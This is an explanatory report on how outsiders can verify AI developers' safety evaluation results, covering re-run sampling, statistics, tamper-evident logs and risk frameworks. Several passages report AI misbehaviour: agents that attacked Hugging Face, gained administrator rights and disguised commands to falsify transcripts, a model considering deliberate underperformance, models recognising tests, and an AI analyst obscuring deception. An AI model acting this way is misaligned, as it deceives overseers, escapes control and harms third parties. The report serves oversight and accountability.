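The computing for re-runs can be expensive. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, lists costs of about $17,000 to $50,000 per run of one OpenAI model on a single benchmark. Thirty re-runs at those prices would cost about $0.5 million to $1.5 million.

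### What a sample can find

Suppose a developer reports N results, d of them are wrong, and the verifier re-runs n results chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one wrong result is:

1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of different samples of n results that the verifier could draw from N. C(N−d, n) is the number of those samples that contain only correct results. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of missing every error.

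Suppose three of 60 results are wrong and the verifier re-runs ten. It misses all the errors only if all three are among the 50 results it does not re-run. The chance of that is 50/60 × 49/59 × 48/58, or about 57 percent, so the chance of catching at least one error is about 43 percent. The table gives the chance of catching at least one error in other cases with 60 results.

| Wrong results | 10 re-runs | 20 re-runs | 30 re-runs |
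|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 43% | 71% | 88% |
| 6 | 68% | 92% | 99% |

Re-running a small sample will probably reveal widespread carelessness but can easily miss a single bad result. If three of 60 results were wrong, the verifier would have to re-run 38 to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one error.

These figures also assume that re-running a faulty evaluation always reveals the error. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of three errors with ten re-runs falls from 43 to 23 percent.

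A verifier can catch errors with far fewer re-runs by choosing results according to risk, as the Frontier Model Forum advises. Suppose 20 of the 60 results are surprising or close to a danger threshold, and all three errors are among them. Re-running a random ten of those 20 gives an 89 percent chance of catching at least one error, about the same as re-running a random 30 of all 60.

The verifier may be wrong about which results are risky, or the developer may be able to predict which ones it will consider risky. If all three errors are among the other 40 results, a verifier that re-runs only the results it considers risky will find none of them. It can guard against this at little loss by using two of its ten re-runs on the other 40.

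| | Ten from all 60 | Ten from the risky 20 | Eight from the risky 20, two from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three errors are in the risky group | 43% | 89% | 81% |
| All three errors are elsewhere | 43% | 0% | 15% |

### Why the developer has to commit first

Re-running a sample can also discourage misreporting in results outside the sample. In the simplest model of deterrence, a company should expect to lose by misreporting if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain.

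Suppose the invented developer could avoid a $50 million release delay by altering just one result to hide a crossed danger line. If the verifier re-runs ten of 60 results at random, it has a one in six chance of picking the altered one, so the penalty must exceed $300 million to deter the developer. With 30 re-runs, the penalty must exceed $100 million. If the verifier always re-runs results close to a danger line, and the re-run reveals the alteration, a penalty just above $50 million is enough.

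Current fines are much smaller. California's frontier AI law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own safety framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A fine of that size wouldn't outweigh a $50 million gain even if detection were certain, although lawsuits and lost customers would add to the cost.

The deterrent also depends on when the sample is drawn. If the developer knows in advance which ten results the verifier will repeat, it can prepare those carefully and misreport the rest. If it can still edit its results after the draw, it can correct the ones in the sample and leave the others. So the developer should first file its complete list of results with the verifier, including the model version and settings for each. The verifier should draw the sample only after that, using a source of randomness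 the developer can't influence. The formula covers only the listed results, so it offers no protection against runs the developer left out.

Published results can change after release, as they did for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which launched on September 3, 2026. Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post and found that Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes false statements, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and later back to 4.2. The reported score of an older OpenAI model on a hacking test rose from 5.5 to 11.5 percent. OpenAI then said it was looking into restoring the lower figure, because the higher one came from a setting that customers can't buy.

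A verifier who drew a sample that afternoon would have had to ask which version of the post to check. Forlini's account doesn't show that OpenAI changed the figures to mislead anyone, and some of the changes favored its rival Anthropic. OpenAI said it was making fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate. A developer that has committed to its results can still correct them if it records each change and the reason. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini he would like the industry to adopt such a norm.

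### What the EPA caught and what it missed

In 2012, the EPA's repeat tests showed that Hyundai and Kia had overstated the fuel economy of many of their cars. The US government later alleged that the companies had used favorable results from a large number of tests instead of the average, and in 2014 they agreed to pay a $100 million civil penalty. The invented developer did much the same when it ran its test five times and reported only the lowest count. The EPA got different results because it hadn't selected its measurements in this way.

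Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that used the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other signals to recognize the EPA's laboratory test and turn the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Testing more cars wouldn't have exposed this, because every car would have passed the same test in the same laboratory.

Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem with a different test, in which they attached portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, and the researchers published the results in 2014. California's regulator and the EPA pressed the company for an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted to using the software in September 2015.

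Volkswagen risked a legal penalty of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars initially involved. Even a one-in-ten chance of detection would have meant an expected loss of up to $1.8 billion. The company cheated anyway, perhaps because its engineers thought the test would never expose them, since they had designed the software to recognize it. Volkswagen eventually agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, in addition to compensating owners.

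After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car under conditions drivers would meet in normal use. An AI verifier who only re-runs the developer's code is in the same position as the EPA's Ann Arbor laboratory before 2015, because the developer knows the tests in advance. An AI model may also recognize that it is being tested, even if nobody at the company intended it to. The verifier should therefore spend part of its budget on its own tests that neither the developer nor the model has seen.

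### When is a different score a wrong score?

Suppose the developer reports that its model solved 34 percent of 100 tasks, and the verifier's re-run gives 42 percent. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the verifier needs to know how large a gap chance alone would produce.

The usual measure is the standard error. For a score p on n tasks it is the square root of p(1−p)/n, which gives nearly 5 points for each of these scores. For the difference between two scores, the verifier adds the squares of the two standard errors and takes the square root:

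√(0.34 × 0.66/100 + 0.42 × 0.58/100) ≈ 0.068

The standard error of the difference is thus about 7 points. The 8-point gap is little more than one standard error, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. On 1,000 tasks, the standard error would be about 2 points, so the same gap would be nearly four standard errors and would arise by chance only about once in 5,000 comparisons.

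The calculation treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks. If the verifier uses the same 100 tasks, chance usually causes a smaller gap between the scores. Suppose the model always solves 30 of the tasks, never solves 60, and solves the remaining ten half the time. Two honestly reported scores would then typically differ by only about 2 points, and a gap of 8 would be suspicious. A verifier can estimate how much scores vary by chance by running each task several times and comparing the results task by task.

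A dishonest developer can also exploit noise. If it runs a 100-task test five times and reports the lowest score, it will understate the model's ability by nearly 6 points on average, and a verifier could mistake that gap for noise in any single re-run. A pattern across several re-runs is harder to attribute to chance. By chance alone, each re-run would be about as likely to score above the reported result as below it. If a verifier re-ran ten different evaluations once each, all ten would score higher than reported only about once in 1,000 times.

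Small tests are especially noisy. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts for the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems in the hardest tier, two of them public, which leaves 41 for scoring. On September 3, OpenAI's launch post first listed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model at 87.8 percent on this tier, then at 78 percent, and the next day at 83 percent. These scores match 36, 32 and 34 solved problems out of 41. The standard error of a single score near 83 percent is about 6 points, so changes of this size are unremarkable.

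Readers can't make this calculation for the hallucination rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card didn't give the number of test items.

A verifier has to interpret a score of zero with the same care. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that the company built after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It examines whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the targets it has permission to touch. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond them in 48 percent of cases, and Astra in none. A gap that wide can't be noise unless the test had only a handful of cases. But if a model has no violations in 100 cases, its true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and one violation in a re-run wouldn't prove the report wrong. With no violations in 1,000 cases, the true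 rate is unlikely to exceed 0.3 percent.

### When settings change the score

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the FrontierMath problems, when no other model had solved more than about 2 percent. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model had a great deal of computing power for each problem. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI published its own results for the released model on April 18, 2025, and found a score of about 10 percent.

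The gap of about 15 points is too large to be explained by chance. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290, and with those numbers the standard error of the difference is just under 4 points. Epoch suggested that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power, or the earlier set of problems. Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reported that OpenAI's figure was probably an upper bound, from a version that used more computing power than the public one. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that ARC Prize, using a different test, also found that the released o3 performed much worse than the December preview.

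Epoch and OpenAI had already reported different scores for a smaller model, o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes OpenAI's figure of over 32 percent and Epoch's of 11 percent, along with Epoch's admission that "We lack full insight into their methods." An outsider who doesn't know the original settings can find a gap but can't tell which side caused it.

Epoch did have one advantage that most verifiers would want, a private set of problems. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had many of its problems and solutions before it announced o3, but Epoch held this set back so that it could still test independently, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI had also agreed, though only verbally, not to train its models on the material.

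The benchmark itself was also flawed. In June 2026, Epoch released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, after finding errors in 42 percent of them. The scores from 2025 came from the old version, so some of the problems behind both OpenAI's figure and Epoch's were probably faulty. (Newer models have since left both o3 scores far behind.)

ARC Prize's September 2026 comparison is more informative because one organization ran both tests. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, in two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). Astra scored 62.7 percent in ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's earlier reasoning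 and condense long conversations.

The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the Standard harness.

Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the other harness to find out what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison was between Sol's score and the 62.7 percent Astra got on that same harness.

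An outsider's lower score can also be misleading. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games in ARC Prize's official harness, but 38.3 percent after OpenAI changed how the harness handled the model's memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its point.

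For a test of a dangerous ability, the higher score is usually the relevant one. An attacker would use whatever settings worked best, so a danger line of 80 percent on a test like this one should count as crossed even if the model scores 62.7 percent in a standard harness. According to a note on OpenAI's launch post, its scores were the maximum at any level of reasoning effort. That is a sensible rule for dangerous abilities too, but there the developer has an incentive to report a lower score, which spares it from adding safeguards. A verifier can look for understated scores by comparing the settings in a developer's danger tests with those behind its advertised scores. If the danger tests used a weaker harness or less reasoning, the developer should have to explain why.

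### How much outside replication is there?

Most published scores have never been measured a second time. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases. These differences may come from different settings rather than mistakes, but readers usually can't tell which. On measures that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers had filled in none of the basic fields needed to repeat a test, and the outsiders only 16.6 percent.

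That collection covers AI benchmarks in general. Replication looks equally rare in safety work, based on a much smaller sample. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on AI alignment, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack test of its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as about 28 percent, and Navaie classified the papers himself. They are all research publications, so the result is weak evidence of how often outsiders repeat the tests behind a system card.

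Developers have promised little outside replication of their tests. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. One criterion asks whether outside parties repeat the company's tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic received 50 percent, OpenAI and Amazon 25 percent, and Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI 10 percent. The other five companies received zero. These scores are a generous measure of replication, because the criterion also credits companies that hand the tests over to an outsider entirely. Commitments to have outsiders repeat safeguard tests were rarer still, with ten of the 12 companies scoring 10 percent or below.

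The scores are based on what companies have written down, and a company may do more in practice than it promises. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since the study, so its score may no longer apply.

The wording of the companies' promises matters more than their scores. Stelling and colleagues found that the companies could still choose whether to involve outsiders. A company that decides whether a re-run happens can also influence which results it covers. If it does, the verifier's sample isn't random and the detection chances above don't apply. None of the 12 companies committed to letting outside evaluators write up their findings independently, so a verifier could find an error and still need the developer's permission to publish it.

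## What records make an AI evaluation checkable?

A verifier who re-runs a sample of results can only draw it from those the developer has listed. To find out how the developer got those results, and whether it left any out, the verifier needs the run log, the full record of an evaluation. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that fixes a software bug. The agent gets the same score whether it understood the bug or copied the repair from the project's stored history.

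### What a complete log holds

Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into what the agent received, what it did, and its submission with the grading. The table divides these parts further and adds the runs and tasks not included in the final score.

| Item in the log | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model checkpoint (the exact saved version) and active safeguards | Is this the model the developer sells, and could refusals have lowered the score? |
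| System prompt and task instructions | What did the staff tell the model to do, and did any instructions conflict? |
| Tools, version of the harness, and limits on time and computing | Could the model have done the task with what it had? |
| Sampling settings, such as reasoning effort and attempts per task | Did the developer use weaker settings here than for its advertised scores? |
| Full transcripts, with reasoning, tool calls and error messages | Did the model solve the task, cheat, refuse, or run into a broken tool? |
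| The grader, its prompts, what it received and each verdict | Would a fair grader have reached the same verdict? |
| Failed and abandoned runs | How many attempts lie behind the reported score? |
| Excluded tasks, with the reason and date | Did the developer drop tasks after seeing the results? |

Even the instructions can be hard to reconstruct, because the test's designers, the developer of the agent software and the model's provider may each have written some of them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test in which the agent software's instructions on how to decline a question conflicted with the test's own. Models sometimes submitted their reason for declining as their answer, and the grader marked it wrong. A verifier who saw only one set of instructions would have blamed the models.

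Graders cause similar errors. One task in CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce published research, asks for the color of a line on a chart. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, found that the grader accepted "blue" and rejected "light blue". Anyone who can see the submission next to the expected answer can easily spot this error.

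### The lowest of ten runs

A developer can keep perfect records of one run and still mislead by leaving out the others. Suppose a model has a 42 percent chance of solving any given research task, and the developer's danger line is 40 percent. The developer runs ten tests, each on 100 fresh tasks, and reports only the lowest score.

The standard error of each score is about 5 points, and the lowest of ten scores falls on average about 1.5 standard errors below the true value. The developer will therefore report something near 34 percent. A single honest run would fall below the danger line about three times in ten, whereas the lowest of ten runs falls below it about 97 percent of the time. (Reusing the same tasks would usually make the scores vary less, so the developer would gain less by choosing among them.)

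The log of the reported run would pass every check, because it names the right model, the transcripts are genuine, and re-scoring them gives 34 again. A re-run would probably score closer to 42, but two runs of 100 tasks often differ by that much by chance. Only a register of all ten runs shows that the developer chose which one to report. The register also gives the verifier a better estimate, because the average over 1,000 tasks has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

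Staff can bias which runs they keep without being dishonest. Test software crashes, and staff have good reason to discard a run that a crash spoiled. But if they look harder for faults in runs with alarming scores, they will discard more of those than of runs with reassuring scores. The register should therefore give a reason for every discarded run, preferably one that staff wrote before they saw the score.

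McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model to get a good result on a general benchmark. They think similar problems might arise in safety testing, where a low score is more convenient for the company.

### How drug regulators deal with missing results

Drug companies must notify the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they test a new drug on people, so the agency knows about trials the companies never publish. In 2008 Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues used the agency's files to check the published evidence on 12 antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, and the researchers judged that 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive. Readers couldn't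 have discovered this from the published papers.

Clinical trial registration is now largely public. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials unless they were registered before the first patient enrolled, and a 2007 US law requires companies to register most drug trials beyond the earliest stage.

FDA inspectors can also check the records behind the reported numbers. The doctors who run a trial must keep a case history for every patient, including those who drop out, and let inspectors read and copy it. The history includes hospital charts and nurses' notes, so an inspector can check a blood-pressure reading in the company's submission against the patient's chart. If the records are electronic, the software must log each change with a time stamp and keep the earlier entries readable.

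The equivalent for AI would be a right to open any transcript behind a reported score, along with a record of every run the developer started. A verifier would still have less independent records than an FDA inspector. In a drug trial, hospitals write the charts, and their staff usually don't work for the drug company. An AI developer runs both the model and the test and stores the results on its own computers.

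### Making records hard to alter or omit

Pre-registration, or filing the test plan before the test, is routine in medicine and uncommon in AI safety testing, although it needs no new technology. The plan should state the number of runs, the rules for discarding a run, and the score that would change the developer's conclusion.

A developer that wants to keep its plan or log confidential, as OpenAI did with its danger thresholds, can deposit a hash of the file with a third party on the day of the test. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different string. Nobody can work back from the string to the file. When the verifier later receives the file, it computes the hash again, and a match shows that nobody has altered the file since the deposit. If the file is very short, such as a single threshold, an outsider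 could guess its contents by hashing every likely number, so the developer should add random text before hashing it.

A hash doesn't show that the log was accurate on the day of the deposit, or that the developer deposited every log. Two additions help with omissions:

- The test software deposits an entry when a run starts, before anyone knows the score. An abandoned run then leaves an entry with no result.
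- Each new entry includes the hash of the one before. Nobody can then delete the seventh run without breaking the chain from that point on.

The mathematics is decades old, and web browsers already rely on similar public logs to catch fraudulent website certificates. AI developers don't appear to routinely deposit their test records this way, though the cost would be small.

Append-only storage accepts new records but blocks changes and deletions for a set period. Cloud companies sell it, and US securities rules have long allowed brokers to use it for the electronic records they must keep. Its protection depends on who administers it and whether staff send every record there. The tested model shouldn't have access to it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) recommends keeping monitoring records outside the test environment so that the agents can't change them.

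None of the three methods can detect a test that a developer runs outside the system and never registers. Matching logs against compute use is meant to reveal such tests, but the techniques are immature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors might do this for treaties between states. They would repeat part of the declared work to confirm what it was, add up the computing that all the declared work required, and compare the total with readings from power meters or other sensors in the data center. Baker and colleagues say the approach still has unsolved technical problems.

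Their proposals also target projects that use thousands of chips for months, and an evaluation is far smaller. If a company spent $1 billion a month on computing, nine hidden runs at $50,000 each would make up less than 0.05 percent of its monthly bill, too little to detect with a power meter. A verifier would do better to compare the register with the list of jobs kept by the software that assigns processors to staff. The developer controls that list too, but it would have to alter both sets of records to hide a run.

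### What Inspect stores and STREAM asks for

Inspect is free testing software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect automatically writes a log for every evaluation. The log holds the model's name and settings, the token counts, and each task with its input, output, expected answer and score. A command extracts the configuration from a log so someone else can repeat the run.

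If a run crashes or someone cancels it, Inspect still writes a log and records the run's status. A retry creates a new file with the same task identifier and leaves the old one in place, so a verifier can connect the two. Inspect also records the request IDs that several model providers assign. An outside tester could use these to ask the provider for matching records, but a developer testing its own model would hold both sets of records.

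Staff can correct a score with a function that keeps the old value and records who changed it, when and why. But they can also load a log, change it and save it again without using that function, or delete the file. Inspect produces nearly everything in the table above, but an accurate history of changes still depends on the honesty of the people who hold the files. By default, Inspect saves the raw exchange with the model provider only for the first few calls and for errors, so a verifier who wants all of it has to ask before the run.

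STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, has 28 criteria for what developers should publish about chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers should state the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the grading process and the number of runs. They should also say what result would have overturned their conclusion and whether they registered that result in advance. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it has seen the detail.

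McCaslin and colleagues limited the standard to the quality of reporting, so a developer can meet it with a badly designed test or a false statement. For example, a developer that ran a test ten times and reported one run would appear to meet the criterion on runs unless somebody compared the statement with a register.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports failed to meet the same seven of the 23 criteria compared, including full elicitation details and the conditions that would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. The reports predate the standard, so they show what developers chose to publish without it.

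Their study also shows that the choice of question format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which each question had one correct option. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but readers had no way to know that it might hide an improvement.

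### What reading the logs has revealed

A long agent task can use between 100 million and 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than a person can read, so researchers use AI models to search the transcripts. The UK institute helped develop Inspect Scout for this purpose, and Transluce offers a similar tool, Docent, that imports Inspect's logs.

Kirgis and colleagues used Docent on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. AI judges then read the transcripts without seeing the scores, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They found contradictory policies, ambiguous instructions, or errors in the database or grading in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing these tasks raised the average agent's chance of solving a task five times out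 of five from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. Removing tasks that nearly every agent fails will always raise the average, so the size of the correction depends on the manual checks. Another research group had independently found many of the same faults.

Other log reviews have found errors that would matter more in a danger test. Mohl and colleagues cite a review of 6,390 transcripts by AISI researchers, in which one model used the submission tool to refuse about 30 percent of its tasks. An automatic grader counts such refusals as failures, which makes the model look less capable than it is. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on purpose and then answered honestly. Its score did not reflect this. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that logs showed, only after the runs were finished, that an agent supplied with a benchmark had test examples in its instructions.

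AI readers are still unreliable. Mohl and colleagues had two models look for four kinds of fault and compared the results with human judgments. On a score that penalized both missed faults and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, results ranged from 0.14 for broken tools to 0.74 for tasks that a model could pass by guessing. The human graders could see the models' findings, which may have made the two agree more often.

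Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts a verifier needs to read. If 5 percent of transcripts were faulty and a human reader noticed 80 percent of faults, the reader would find a fault in 4 percent of transcripts on average. The chance of finding none in 75 transcripts would then be 0.96^75, or just under 5 percent. A verifier who finds no faults in 75 transcripts can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 5 percent are faulty. An AI reader that notices only half of the faults needs to read about 120 for the same confidence. Neither will find faults that leave no trace in a transcript, such as some errors in the scoring program.

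### The records of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test found ways to communicate with one another and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

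OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited the team back twice after they raised questions and pointed out that the data were incomplete, for a total of six days on site. The team spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some the team already had, from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. In total, the team had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

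The team used the board to test whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had the right agents for well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity, but because many transcripts had gaps, they had a record of only a bit over 90 percent of the activity itself. An ordinary evaluation doesn't leave a second record like this, so a verifier would need a register to make the same check.

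The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't recover them with the time and computing available. The team estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. They couldn't question the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and ended its own researchers' access.

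The agents had also tried to falsify the records. They believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to edit them. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had disguised at least one command as a different one. All the cases the team found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR noted that a good enough forgery might go undetected. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights on the computers that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out. Storage that the agents couldn't reach would have removed most of this doubt.

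The team didn't have time to read the material themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The same model had powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. Its analysis was more than a thousand pages long and contained errors that the team missed for some time. One early chart left out a large amount of data. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and it described one plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. METR saw no sign that the model was lying but wasn't confident that its staff would have noticed.

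The investigation covered seven agreed questions and only events up to July 13, so it left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR also wants independent investigations to look for the causes of such behavior in a model's training, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

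## Who decides which risks and capabilities are tested?

With a complete set of logs, a verifier can check every test a developer ran. The logs don't cover risks the developer never tested for, and a verifier can't tell from them whether its danger threshold was sensible. The developer usually makes these choices before a verifier arrives. A verifier who checks the developer's claim against those choices can sign an accurate attestation that reassures readers more than it should.

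In the invented example, a developer's model solved 46 of 100 research tasks, below the danger line of 50. Even if the scoring program works and the staff report honestly, the developer made at least seven choices that could have favored it.

| Choice | A favorable version | What a verifier could accurately confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Test AI research and hacking, but not manipulation | The developer ran every test its policy names |
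| Threat model (who does the harm, and how) | Assume a lone novice instead of a trained team | The model gives a novice little help |
| Threshold | Draw the line at 50 when 40 would already be worrying | The score is below the line |
| Model version | Test a checkpoint saved before the last round of training | That checkpoint solved 46 tasks |
| Elicitation budget | Allow one attempt per task | The staff used the settings they describe |
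| Timing | Test after two months of use inside the company | All tests finished before the public release |
| Final results | Call a second run, which scored 52, "exploratory" | The official run scored 46 |

### How one choice can settle the result

Whether a model crosses a threshold often depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California and EU rules, sets three tiers of biological and chemical ability. A model reaches the second tier if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, which is a stricter baseline than the previous model. Suppose novices complete 10 percent of a set of laboratory-planning tasks with 2021 tools, 24 percent with last year's model and 30 percent with the new one. The new model adds 20 points over the 2021 tools but 6 over last year's model. A company that measured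 each model against its predecessor could truthfully report small gains for years while the total grew.

The elicitation budget, such as the number of attempts allowed per task, can matter just as much. Suppose the model always solves 32 of the 100 research tasks, never solves 40, and solves the other 28 half the time. With one attempt per task, it solves 46 on average. With two, it solves 53 on average, because it fails both on only a quarter of the 28. Two attempts are the fairer test if a user could tell which one worked, as an engineer running experiments often can. OpenAI says it treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do and adds safety margins. A verifier would want to know how large those margins are.

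OpenAI also treats low and high scores differently. Under its framework, a low score on some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. OpenAI then weighs further evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the model, and makes a "holistic judgment". This is reasonable because the tests are crude proxies. But if staff look for further evidence mainly after inconvenient scores, they will place some borderline models below the threshold that they would have placed above it had they scrutinized all scores equally. OpenAI partly offsets this by sometimes treating a model as having reached the threshold when it can't rule that out.

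Testers can miss a risk entirely if they test at the wrong time or on the wrong version of a model. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that such a test couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it wants access inside developers, but most of the agents in that attack did run on an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies "in some cases" to models that the company uses only internally, when the risk is that a model will get around human oversight.

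Even a late test may cover a slightly different model from the one released. In February 2026, Apollo Research assessed a near-final checkpoint, which it describes in *Scheming research* as representative of GPT-5.3-Codex. That may well be right, but a verifier could check by repeating a few tests on the released version.

### Which risks the frameworks track

A developer's safety framework determines which abilities can trigger a response. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before release for models that reach the High level in a tracked category, and during development as well for those that reach Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity and called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI also has "research categories", such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance),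 for which it is still developing tests.

The table compares OpenAI's framework with three others. Companies revise these documents often, so the dates matter.

| Risk | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (February 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Amazon (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tests, but no formal threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
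| Automated AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Models that work against their developer | Research category | Threshold for sabotage | Exploratory approach | None |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Handled elsewhere | None | Threshold | None |

If a verifier confirmed that each of the four companies had followed its own framework, the four confirmations would cover different dangers. None of the frameworks sets a threshold for emotional dependence on AI or for encouraging self-harm, two of the risks that Brundage and colleagues say auditors should examine.

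Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Some commitments had also weakened between versions. Unless a company published a log of changes with reasons, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it had learned something or lowered its standards.

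OpenAI's framework may soon change again. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

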